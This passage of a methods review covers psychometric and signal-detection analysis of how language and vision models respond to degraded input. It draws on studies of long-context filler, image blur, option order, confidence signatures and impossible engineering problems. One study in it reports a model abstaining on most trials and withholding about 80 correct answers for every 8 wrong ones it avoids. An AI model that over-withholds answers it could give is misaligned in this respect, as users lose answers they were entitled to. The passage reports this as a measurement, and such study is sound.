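Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that the damage from a long context depends on what text fills it. Five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters had to find a four-digit code in a long context. When the filler was neutral text, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% correct up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the one with the code, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of that loss came from statements that gave a different code for the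 same item. Hiding the neutral filler from the model while keeping the other tokens at their original positions lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens.

Whitespace also affects scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. The two papers are therefore compatible, since the whitespace itself may largely explain the 2025 result.

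In a truncation study, the safest choice is to replace each deleted sentence with an irrelevant one of equal length. The replacement should not resemble the missing fact. Replacing "the bridge opened in 1931" with "the tunnel opened in 1934" removes evidence but also adds a competing date. Liu's evidence comes from small models on one artificial retrieval task, so studies of larger models still need a full-length control with neutral text.

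### Degrading what the model receives

Many vision models shrink a picture before processing it. If a picture shrinks from 1,344 pixels wide to 336, a blur 4 pixels wide becomes 1 pixel wide. Each new pixel also averages 16 old ones, which cuts independent pixel noise to a quarter. The model can therefore receive a nearly clean image even when the one the researcher sees is badly damaged.

Vankadaru and DuTell measured the consequences in eleven open models. They kept only the pictures for which a model gave the expected answer ("parrot") when it saw no image, and then tested whether the picture could change the answer to "eagle". They described the outcome with a logistic formula:

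log-odds(image wins) = a × log τ − b × π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, equal to 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of width σ, and π is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without the image. The weights a and b describe how much clarity and expectation matter.

For three models that take a fixed input of 336 or 224 pixels, the clarity weights were 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 when the researchers resized the picture before adding blur and noise. When they degraded the full-size picture instead, the weights were 0.06, 0.07 and −0.01, which made it look as if the models ignored image quality. By the formula, if a model follows the image 73% of the time, a blur with σ = 3 would reduce that to 57% at a weight of 0.31, but only to 70% at a weight of 0.06.

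When the degradation was applied properly, both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose weight for expectation was uncertain. The two influences were additive. In the fits at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the share of image-based answers by 20 to 48 points whether the expectation was weak or strong.

### Matching damage to text and damage to images

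Is a blur of radius 2 worse than corrupting 18% of the characters? Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, faced this question when they compared how models respond to unreadable text and unreadable images. They built two ladders:

| Level | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Light | Blur of radius 1 | 8% of characters corrupted |
| Moderate | Blur of radius 2, pixel noise of 15 | 18% corrupted |
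| Heavy | Blur of radius 3, pixel noise of 25, contrast cut to 0.7 | 35% corrupted |

Each prompt combined a picture of one maths problem with the text of another, so the answer revealed which source the model had followed. The researchers damaged one source and left the other clean. They measured preference as the average log-probability per token of the text's answer minus that of the image's answer:

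m = (1/|a_T|) log p(a_T) − (1/|a_I|) log p(a_I)

where |a| is the number of tokens in an answer. Five of six open models shifted more when the text was damaged than when the image was. For 229 conflicts between a chart and a written report, all six did the reverse and moved further from a damaged chart than from a damaged report. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash followed the same pattern on the charts.

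Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that severity levels with the same name are not equivalent across types of damage. Heavy character noise, for example, might destroy more information than heavy blur. They therefore gave each model the damaged source alone and recorded the fall in its accuracy as a proportion of its clean accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. They then calculated the shift in preference per unit of lost accuracy.

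The overall pattern stayed the same after this correction, but one result changed. On the larger maths set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had seemed to respond almost equally to the two kinds of damage, with a difference of +0.06. After the correction, the difference was −0.99, a clearly stronger response to image damage.

The correction has limits. Each slope is estimated from three damaged levels, and the preference measure agreed with the answer the model wrote in only 75% of the cases where the researchers could tell which source the answer matched. They also left the resizing to each model's own software, so the same blur radius may have degraded the image more for some models than for others. A stronger design would choose the levels in advance so that corresponding levels in the two series reduce single-source accuracy by the same amount.

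### Option orders and many exemplars

The layout of the options can reveal the answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% on a five-option task about volume without seeing any images, because the options had a fixed layout. Random guessing would score 20%, but anyone who fitted a curve to that task with an assumed floor of 0.20 would attribute to the images information the model got from the layout.

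Presenting each question in several option orders exposes such cues and averages out a preference for one letter. Kumaran and colleagues asked each question about the blurred scenes twice, with the two letters swapped. If a model gives the letter M a bonus of 0.5 logits, the bonus helps "yes" once and "no" once, so it cancels in the average. Swapping letters does not cancel a preference for "yes" itself. Qwen2.5-VL strongly preferred "yes", so the researchers analysed only questions whose true answer was yes. Without questions whose true answer was no, a false-alarm rate or d′ cannot be calculated.

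The number of answer options also affects accuracy. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, gave people and models the same 192 visual questions with two options and with the original two to five. Accuracy with the original options was 16 to 21 points lower for people and 18 to 26 points lower for models. A curve that pools questions with different numbers of options therefore mixes different accuracy floors.

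A person who sees the same faint image 50 times has slightly different internal evidence each time, and that variation gives the psychometric curve its slope. A deterministic model computes the same logits every time for the same input, so 50 repeats contain no more information than one. Sampling at a higher temperature varies the answers, but this variation comes from the random draw of tokens, not from the evidence.

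Kumaran and colleagues therefore created many examples at each level. They drew new noise patches for every trial while keeping the contrast difference fixed, and shifted circles by up to 6 pixels while keeping the size ratio fixed. For text, the equivalent is to corrupt different characters at the same rate or to use many questions at the same level.

### Fitting the curve

Suppose nᵢ questions at level xᵢ bring kᵢ correct answers. A maximum-likelihood fit looks for the guess rate, lapse rate, midpoint and slope that make these counts most probable, by maximising

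Σᵢ [kᵢ log P(xᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) log(1 − P(xᵢ))]

The formula penalizes an error heavily where the curve predicts near-certain success. Wichmann and Hill illustrate this with an imaginary observer who completes six blocks of a two-choice task and makes no errors at the strongest stimulus until the last trial, when a blink leads to a wrong guess. If the lapse rate is fixed at zero, that single error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve gave the error a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵, and the fit can make it more probable only by flattening the whole curve. If the lapse rate is free to vary, its fitted value is 0.014 and the slope changes only slightly, to 1.062.

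According to *Fitting the psychometric function*, researchers often set the curve's floor and ceiling to conventional values without checking them, which can bias the midpoint.

Wichmann and Hill allow the lapse rate to vary only between 0 and 0.06, because a person who lapses more often should be motivated to do better or replaced. That limit is too low for a language model. Llama-3-8B got 23% of the clean maths problems wrong, so its curve on that task has a ceiling near 0.77.

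Estimating a free lapse rate also requires data near the ceiling. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting these curves, the estimate is nearly worthless without such data. Errors on the clean input alone are not enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors on the plateau as lapses, because errors on the easiest stimulus may mean that the curve is still climbing. Including a few very light levels of degradation helps. If accuracy is the same at 100%, 95% and 90% of the passage, the curve has probably reached its ceiling.

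At the lower end of the curve, Wichmann and Hill fix the guess rate at 0.5 because their observers choose between two options. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, an animal study, offers a better precedent for language models. It sets the guess rate to the response rate on catch trials, which contain no stimulus. The equivalent in a degradation study is the no-input condition. We can include its answers in the fit as another level, so that the midpoint and slope estimates reflect uncertainty about the guess rate. If we assume a guess rate of zero for open questions, one correct answer without the passage can distort the curve, just as the blink can.

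A curve fitted on a signed axis has an asymptote at each end and no guess rate in the usual sense. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* fits a separate lapse rate for each side, which allows for an observer that makes more errors when one particular answer is correct.

The levels should be closest together where accuracy changes fastest. For one blurred-scene task, Kumaran and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL at blur widths of 0, 2 and 4, then in steps of 0.25 up to 10, then in wider steps up to 30.

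Bootstrapping estimates the uncertainty of the fitted values. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* describes a standard version, in which a program simulates new answers from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the midpoints of these curves gives the 95% confidence interval for the original midpoint.

This version treats every answer as independent, which is wrong when the same questions appear at every level. With 200 questions at ten levels there are 2,000 answers, but a question that is easy at one level tends to be easy at the others. A better bootstrap draws whole questions at random and keeps each question's answers at all levels together. Ghosh and colleagues resampled matched items this way, and Vankadaru and DuTell clustered their intervals by image.

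### How abrupt failures average into a smooth curve

Suppose the model answers each of five questions correctly whenever it has enough of that question's passage, and incorrectly otherwise. Question A needs 20% of its passage, B needs 40%, C 50%, D 60% and E 80%.

| Passage kept | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
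| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share correct | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The bottom row climbs gradually because the questions break at different points, although each one breaks abruptly. The slope of a fitted curve therefore describes only how widely the breaking points are spread, not a gradual decline in the model's use of the evidence on any one question.

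Real questions may combine both kinds of variation. If each question has a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of s, and the midpoints are normally distributed with a standard deviation of m, the pooled curve has a standard deviation of √(s² + m²). With s = 5 percentage points of the passage and m = 15, that is 15.8, and the pooled slope is about a third of the slope within a question. The same model would therefore get a shallower curve on a set of questions whose midpoints vary more.

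Truncation is especially likely to produce a gradual curve even when each answer depends on a single fact. If that fact is equally likely to be anywhere in the passage, cutting from the end gives a straight line from floor to ceiling.

Some evidence suggests that items differ widely. In *Believing Is Seeing*, image clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation (measured as deviance) in outcomes on held-out pictures, so outcomes depended mostly on the particulars of each case. Abrupt failure also seems plausible. In Liu's retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share of attention it put on the code's tokens when answering fell to about 0.35, and below that the loss rose steeply. This is a correlation pooled across many trials, so it doesn't prove that each question has a sharp breaking point.

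A score of 50% on the pooled curve can come from variation between questions or within them. A researcher can tell which by corrupting each question at the same rate with, say, ten different random seeds. If the model answers half of the questions correctly all ten times and the other half never, the variation is between questions. If it answers every question correctly about five times, the variation is within them.

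The fit can also give each question its own midpoint. Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) did this in *Learning to Observe*, where 120 people looked for exposure changes in 300 photographs. The researchers fitted separate curves for each person and photograph, and for brightening and darkening, before averaging the thresholds. If there are too few answers per question to fit separate curves, a mixed-effects model can instead estimate a common slope and the average and spread of the midpoints.

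### Fitting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together

A curve of correct answers treats a confabulation and an "I don't know" as the same failure. A multinomial fit keeps them apart by giving each outcome its own probability at every level. With abstention as the reference category, a simple version is

P(correct) = exp(a₁ + b₁x) / D

P(wrong) = exp(a₂ + b₂x) / D

P(abstain) = 1 / D

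where D = 1 + exp(a₁ + b₁x) + exp(a₂ + b₂x). The fit maximises the sum of each outcome's count times the logarithm of its probability.

Suppose x is the share of the passage kept, and the fit gives a₁ = −3, b₁ = 6, a₂ = −1 and b₂ = 1.5. Wrong answers then make up 26% of replies with no passage, 31% with a third of it and 7% with all of it, so the model confabulates most when it has part of the evidence. The curve for correct answers does not show this, because it rises steadily from 4% to 88%.

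A two-stage fit adds the separate floor and ceiling that this version lacks. One psychometric curve, A(x), describes how often the model attempts an answer, and another, R(x), describes how often its attempts are right. Correct answers then have probability A × R, wrong answers A × (1 − R) and abstentions 1 − A. The likelihood splits into two factors, so each curve can be fitted separately in the ordinary way, with its own guess and lapse rates. R covers only the questions the model attempts. If the model abstains on the hardest questions as the input degrades, R can stay high even though the ability to answer the full set falls sharply.

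Researchers also need a rule for replies that fit none of the three categories. In the typo experiment, Liu and colleagues counted a reply to a closed question as wrong if their program could not extract an answer from it. Ghosh and colleagues reported such replies separately and left them out of the preference estimates. Degradation can make replies harder to parse, so counting unparseable replies as wrong may count formatting failures or abstentions as confabulations, while excluding them may leave fewer and less typical questions at the most degraded levels. Reporting unparseable replies as a fourth outcome at every level lets readers see how much either rule could affect the results.

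## Do language models' answers follow psychometric curves?

A fitting program will return an S-shaped curve for almost any data that rise from left to right, so such a curve is weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers. In July 2026, Kumaran and colleagues therefore tested four predictions of statistical decision confidence, a theory neuroscientists developed to study confidence in people and animals.

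### Four signatures

In the theory, an observer choosing between two answers has internal evidence

d = Δ + ε

where Δ is the strength of the stimulus on a signed axis and ε is random noise. The sign of d determines the answer. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct given d, which grows with the distance of d from zero.

Nobody can observe d in a language model, so the researchers used the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. If the logit difference behaves like d, it should leave four signatures in the data:

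1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it grows.
2. The logit difference, with its sign, rises with the signed evidence.
3. Among stimuli of equal difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference (ignoring its sign) are more often correct.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the logit difference gets larger on correct answers and smaller on errors.

The fourth prediction sounds odd, since one might expect an easier picture to make the model more confident whether or not it is right. But as with the ideal observer described earlier, the few errors on easy cases mostly come from evidence that has only just crossed to the wrong side. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the averages are:

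| Evidence strength | Share correct | Average size of d, correct answers | Average size of d, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The last two columns start together and spread apart as the evidence gets stronger, a pattern known as the folded X. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* reports signatures of this theory in the confidence ratings of 28 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving.

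Any score that roughly tracks the evidence would produce the first two signatures. The third and fourth are stricter because they compare answers to equally hard questions, and right answers with wrong ones.

### Contrast, size and shape

The models judged which of two noise patches had higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a rounded square was more angular or more round. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly. Gemini Flash 3, the only reasoning model, did just the contrast task. Its logits become extreme once it has written an answer, so the researchers cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and then asked for the answer. Its accuracy with the shortened reasoning did not differ significantly from its accuracy with the full reasoning.

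Choices followed a rising S-shaped curve in every combination the researchers analysed. The table gives the width of the climb, meaning the change in evidence that takes the curve from 25% to 75%, and the bias that the fitted curve implies when the two patches or circles are equal:

| Task | Model | Width of the climb | Chance of answering "right" or "below" when equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.088 | 38% |
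| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.099 | 45% |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 0.038 | 92% |
| | Gemini Flash 3 | 0.018 | 16% |
| Size | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.090 | 13% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 0.215 | 27% |

Qwen was equally likely to choose either circle when the lower one's radius was about 6% larger than the upper one's. For Gemma 3, the difference was about 7%. A steep curve can also have a strong bias. Gemma 4 was 95.5% correct on contrast, and its curve was much steeper than Qwen's or Gemma 3's, yet it would choose the right-hand patch for nine out of ten equal pairs.

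On the size task, Gemma 4 was right only 50.9% of the time. The researchers left this result out of the analysis because response bias dominated it. Their finding that the signatures hold almost everywhere therefore excludes Gemma 4's failure on a simple visual comparison.

The shape task cannot reveal a bias, because the researchers set zero at the point where each model switched from "angular" to "round", so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with the model's own boundary. The switch came 73% of the way from square to circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3.

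The average logit difference rose steadily with the signed evidence, so the second signature also held. To test the third, the researchers compared answers to stimuli of similar difficulty. Larger logit differences went with higher accuracy in all nine combinations of model and task. On Qwen's contrast judgments, stimulus strength alone predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.864, and adding the logit difference raised this to 0.926.

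The folded X appeared in eight of the nine combinations. For each unit of contrast difference, Qwen's logit difference rose by 8.08 on correct answers and fell by 1.11 on errors. The exception was Gemma 3 on contrast, where the line for errors was flat.

From this, Kumaran and colleagues conclude that answer logits in these tasks carry the evidence needed to work out the probability of being correct. They do not claim that the models calculate this probability. The signatures would look the same if the logits measured raw evidence without allowing for its reliability, and distinguishing these possibilities requires varying the strength and reliability of the evidence separately.

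### City populations

The researchers also asked Qwen which city had more people in each of 50,000 pairs of large cities. This time the model had to answer from memory, and the horizontal axis was the ratio of the two populations.

The curve was much shallower. Qwen was right 61.8% of the time, and the population ratio explained little of the variation in its choices (a pseudo-R² of 0.07, compared with 0.71 for contrast). It also favoured whichever city was labelled A. According to the fitted curve, it would choose A for 67% of pairs with equal populations, and the two answers would be equally likely when city A was only 58% as large as city B.

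Even so, the third and fourth signatures were present. Gemma 3's curve was even shallower, but its folded X was more pronounced, with slopes of +0.68 for correct answers and −0.59 for errors.

A model's confidence can therefore be informative even when its curve is shallow. The true population ratio of two cities is a poor measure of what the model remembers about them, so a pair that looks easy to the researcher may be hard for the model. Likewise, confidence can closely track the remaining evidence even when accuracy declines gradually as a passage shrinks.

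### Keeping or withholding an answer

In a second-stage test, Qwen received the contrast picture again with its earlier answer, and had to either give that answer to the user or abstain. Its instructions were to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being correct.

Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its original answers. The logit difference predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the actual contrast difference. Using both raised the AUROC only to 0.843.

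The researchers call this policy near-optimal because it agreed on 91.6% of trials with a rule that abstains on the smallest logit differences. However, a model that abstained at random on 87.7% of trials would agree with such a rule on about 78% of trials.

Qwen also set its threshold far too high. The answers it withheld were 91.2% correct, compared with the 60% in the instruction. For every 100 trials, it withheld about 80 correct answers to avoid about 8 wrong ones. The researchers had chosen the 60% figure by trial and error, because more permissive prompts made Qwen keep nearly every answer and stricter ones made it abstain nearly always. So Qwen's confidence was good for ranking answers, but the stated percentage did not control its threshold for abstaining.

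### Blurred scenes

The test with blurred 3D scenes is closer to the usual degradation study. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 judged whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether a certain object was present. The slopes below show how the logit difference changed as the picture became clearer. Only the signs of the slopes, not their sizes, can be compared between models.

| Question | Model | Accuracy | Slope, correct answers | Slope, errors |
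|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.8% | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| | Gemini Flash 3 | 73.4% | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Object present | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| | Gemini Flash 3 | 72.1% | +0.62 | +0.14 |

The logit difference still predicted correctness among equally blurred pictures. But the folded X pattern disappeared, because the slope on errors was slightly positive for Qwen's counting and roughly flat in the other three cases.

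Kumaran and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the theory. The folded X follows only if the researcher knows what evidence the observer uses and how the stimulus produces it, and nobody knows either for these scenes. The models may use information the researchers consider irrelevant, ignore information that matters, or combine the evidence suboptimally. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

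The argument is sound, but it could be used to explain away a missing folded X on almost any complex task. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, offer a more specific explanation. The usual derivation of the folded X assumes that the observer can't tell how hard each case is. But a driver looking at a traffic light in heavy rain can see the rain, and should be less confident for that reason alone. In their simulations, an ideal observer with a good estimate of the difficulty was more confident on easier cases, whether its answer was right or wrong. With a very poor estimate, its confidence followed the folded X. Between these extremes, the line for errors changed from rising to falling, so at some point it was flat.

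Blur is visible in a picture, so a good observer would have a rough idea of how blurred each picture is and would be expected to produce flat confidence lines for errors. To test this directly, one could ask the models to rate the blur and see whether those with accurate ratings also lose confidence in their errors as the blur increases.

In a degradation study, a model that notices the damage should therefore become less confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, as the damage increases. Rausch and Zehetleitner also warn against inferring a particular model of confidence from a folded X, because several models of confidence can produce one.

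### When a yes-rate is the only measure

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, fitted psychometric curves to models' answers on a simpler task. They showed noise patterns to eight open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" The patterns ranged from coarse to fine, with 160 contrast levels from 0 to 0.8. The researchers used 25 wordings of the question and 10 different noise images for each combination.

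For each wording and each coarseness, they fitted a Weibull curve to the share of yes answers:

P(yes) = 1 − exp[−(contrast / α)^β]

Here α sets the curve's position and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the curve reaches 50%, and the model's contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold.

The lowest contrast was 0, so the test included blank images. But the formula forces the curve to zero there, so it cannot represent a model that reports patterns in blank images. The formula also has no lapse rate. The paper gives no false-alarm rate or d′.

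A model's yes-rate depends on both its sensitivity and its bias. Suppose a model's internal evidence rises by 10 standard deviations per unit of contrast, and it says yes when the evidence exceeds a cut-off of 1.5. It then says yes to half the images at a contrast of 0.15 and to 7% of blank images. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 reduces the contrast at which it says yes half the time to 0.05, and raises its yes-rate on blank images to 31%. By the paper's measure, its contrast sensitivity has tripled from 6.7 to 20, although its ability to tell patterns from blanks hasn't changed.

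The effect of wording is therefore hard to interpret. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that the answers of the InternVL2.5 models changed considerably with the wording, while LLaVA-1.5-7B was more stable. Some wordings may have moved the model's cut-off, and others may have changed the question. For a picture of filtered noise, "Is there a noise on the image?" differs in literal meaning from "Is there a motif on the image?" Stability isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that always answers yes is also stable.

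Comparing levels of coarseness within one model is safer. If the cut-off stays the same, a bias multiplies all the thresholds by the same factor, so the shape of the sensitivity curve doesn't change. The researchers compared this shape with that of human vision and found correlations from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for its smaller 3B version. In two InternVL3 models, removing detail from photographs hurt recognition most at the levels of coarseness where the measured sensitivity was highest. That suggests the shape reflects something real about the models' vision. The height of the curve lacks this support, but the researchers could settle the matter by reporting how often each model said yes to the blank images.

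### Impossible engineering problems

These visual tasks mostly involve small models making mistakes on fine distinctions. It can be difficult to find a level at which the strongest models of late 2026 fail.

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. A beam collapses above a certain load, and a disk bursts above a certain speed. If a problem states a load or speed beyond the limit, at least one requested quantity doesn't exist, and the model should report "cannot solve" instead of "solved". Evidence strength is how far the stated value exceeds the limit. Problems just below the limit have answers and serve as blank trials.

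The main set had beams up to 30% past the limit and disks up to 6% past it, with a smallest margin of 0.3% for both. In October 2026, the models gave these results:

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Solvable problems wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 |
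| GPT-6-Sol | 19/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7/20 | 12/18 | 0/38 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19/20 | 10/18 | 18/38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3/20 | 18/18 | 0/38 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 17/18 | 0/38 |
| Opus 5 | 1/20 | 9/18 | 0/38 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 5/18 | 0/38 |

GPT-6-Luna shows why the last column is necessary. It rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but also 15 of the 20 solvable ones.

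Yang and Wang also tested the top three models on a finer set, with margins down to 0.01%. Across both sets, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems and GPT-6-Astra rejected 69. None of the three rejected a solvable problem. If a model answers correctly at every level, every curve that reaches its maximum below 0.01% fits equally well, so the slope can't be estimated from the data. The correction for perfect scores described earlier gives Opus 5.5 a d′ of 4.9 on all 70 pairs of problems and 4.5 on the 38 pairs in the main set, a difference due only to the number of questions.

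At the other end, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because each model's median error was at most 0.014% when Yang and Wang asked only for the limit. The three models answered 74 impossible problems as "solved". In 27 of these, all from the two Opus models, the reply stated that the value exceeded the limit or gave a limit below that value.

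How often Opus 5 rejected impossible designs depended heavily on what it was asked. In a new set of problems, it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when asked for a full answer, even though the prompt told it to decline if any quantity had no valid value. When asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 and none of the solvable designs. Of 10 beams only 0.03% or 0.1% past the limit, it rejected none when giving full answers and all 10 when asked only about feasibility. A curve fitted to the full answers would badly underestimate Opus 5's ability to detect small violations.

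Changing the penalty for mistakes had mixed effects. Yang and Wang told the models that a wrong answer would lose nine points and "cannot solve" would score zero. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible disks instead of 5, with no false alarms. Haiku 5.5 rejected more impossible beams, but it also rejected 16 of the 20 solvable ones, up from none.

### Sigmoid, step or no curve

Fable 5.1 came closest to a clean step. On a set of beams with closely spaced margins, it rejected none of the six beams that were 0.03% past the limit and all six that were 0.1% past it. It wrongly rejected none of 30 solvable beams. The set had no level between 0.03% and 0.1%, so the results show only that the rejection rate rises over a range narrower than this gap.

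The step may reflect a tolerance, since an engineer might reasonably treat a load 0.03% too high as equal to the limit. It isn't a fixed threshold, though, because Fable accepted four of the eight beams in the main set that were 0.3% or 1% past the limit. Those problems gave rounded values without saying whether to treat them as exact, so some of those beams could be feasible before rounding.

Yang and Wang looked for a trend in each of the 24 combinations of model and problem type. In seven, the model rejected every impossible problem or none, so there was no trend to test. After correction for multiple tests, only Fable's rejections rose reliably with the margin, and they did so for both beams and disks.

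The fitting program often returned estimates anyway. For Sonnet 5.5 on disks, the fitted midpoint was 0.18%, which is below the smallest margin tested and depends on a single missed problem. For Gemini 4 Argon on beams, it was about 4%, but 15 of that model's 17 misses were calls that returned no answer, mostly because of timeouts, so the curve mainly describes when the model failed to finish. Yang and Wang base their conclusions on the raw counts and treat the fits as descriptions.

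A sigmoid describes the visual comparisons well partly because Kumaran and colleagues placed most of their stimuli near the point where the models became unsure, and collected thousands of answers per task. Yang and Wang had at most six beams or disks at each margin within a set, and several models made no errors even at the smallest margin. A degradation study of a strong model therefore needs a pilot run to find the levels where its answers change. If its answers don't change at any level, the study can report the counts at each level, since a midpoint or slope would add nothing.

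## How can a criterion shift be told apart from a loss of sensitivity?

Take again a model that attempts an answer on 90 of 100 answerable passages and 10 of 100 unanswerable ones. We corrupt the characters in every passage, and the model now attempts only 69 of the answerable ones. It may have become worse at recognising which passages contain the answer. Or it may recognise them as well as before and demand more evidence. The number 69 fits both explanations, but the unanswerable passages tell them apart:

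| Condition | Answerable passages attempted | Unanswerable passages attempted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Corrupted, confused model | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 |
| Corrupted, cautious model | 69% | 2% | 2.55 | 0.78 |

The confused model has lost more than half of its sensitivity, while the cautious model has lost almost none and could start attempting answers again under a more permissive instruction. A study with only answerable questions would show the same drop for both.

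Every degradation level needs both answerable and unanswerable cases or, for image tasks, both patterned and blank images. Both kinds must have the same damage. If the unanswerable passages stayed clean, a model could tell them from the answerable ones by the typing errors alone.

### Three meanings of "criterion"

Researchers use "criterion" for c, for the answering threshold on confidence, and for a raw cut, which is a fixed amount of internal evidence. All three can describe the same behaviour on clean input, but as the input degrades, holding one constant usually changes the others.

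For the clean passages above, the cut lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average unanswerable passage. Suppose corruption doesn't change the evidence from unanswerable passages but weakens the evidence from answerable ones until d′ is 0.99. If the raw cut stays where it was, the model still attempts 10% of the unanswerable passages, but only 39% of the answerable ones. The midpoint between the two distributions, where c is zero, drops from 1.28 to 0.50, so c rises from 0 to 0.79. This is almost exactly the cautious model's c, although here the amount of evidence needed for an attempt hasn't changed.

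A rise in c does not prove that a model now requires stronger evidence before it answers. Hit and false-alarm rates locate the criterion only relative to the two evidence distributions, one for answerable passages and one for unanswerable passages. To compare the criterion's absolute position across levels of degradation, a researcher has to assume that something else stayed fixed, such as the distribution for unanswerable passages.

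### More abstention with the same policy

The answering threshold behaves differently again. Take the two-choice observer from the previous section, whose answer depends on the sign of its evidence x. Suppose that both answers are equally likely to be correct, and that x has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +d′/2 if one is correct and −d′/2 if the other is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the choice is correct is

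confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′|x|))

Confidence reaches 80% when d′|x| = ln 4, or about 1.39. At d′ = 2, the observer therefore answers when x is more than 0.69 from zero. If degradation halves d′, the outcome depends on what the observer holds constant:

| Observer | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, answers above 80% confidence | 62.1% | 4.5% | 33.4% |
| d′ = 1, keeps the 80% confidence threshold | 18.8% | 3.0% | 78.3% |
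| d′ = 1, keeps the raw cut of 0.69 | 42.3% | 11.6% | 46.0% |

The observer with the constant confidence threshold has not changed its policy, but its abstention rate rises from 33% to 78%. A researcher who saw this rise could easily conclude that the damage had made the model more cautious.

The observer with the constant raw cut gives more than twice as many wrong answers, because evidence of 0.69 justified 80% confidence on clean input but justifies only 67% now. To keep its 80% standard, the observer would have to notice that the input had got worse and double the cut. If it doesn't notice, it will go on reporting 80% confidence for the same evidence, so its calibration will also get worse.

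One way to tell a criterion shift from a loss of sensitivity is to plot abstention against confidence at each level of degradation. If the curve stays the same and the model only has low confidence on more questions, its abstention policy hasn't changed.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) made a similar division in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They shifted the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B toward high or low confidence, which moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. They attributed 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed relation between confidence and abstention. The 67% is probably too high, because their measure of confidence included the probability of the "abstain" option, which is very close to the decision they wanted to explain.

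The same researchers measured baseline confidence in a separate run with no option to abstain. A degradation study should do this at every level of degradation, since the abstention instruction may already affect any confidence measured alongside it.

### Why the crossing point drifts

The curve Φ(kx − t) from the first section crosses one half at x = t/k, the criterion divided by the slope. The crossing point therefore moves away from zero when sensitivity falls, even if t stays the same.

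The circle-size judgments of Qwen2.5-VL-7B make this concrete. The curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted corresponds roughly to

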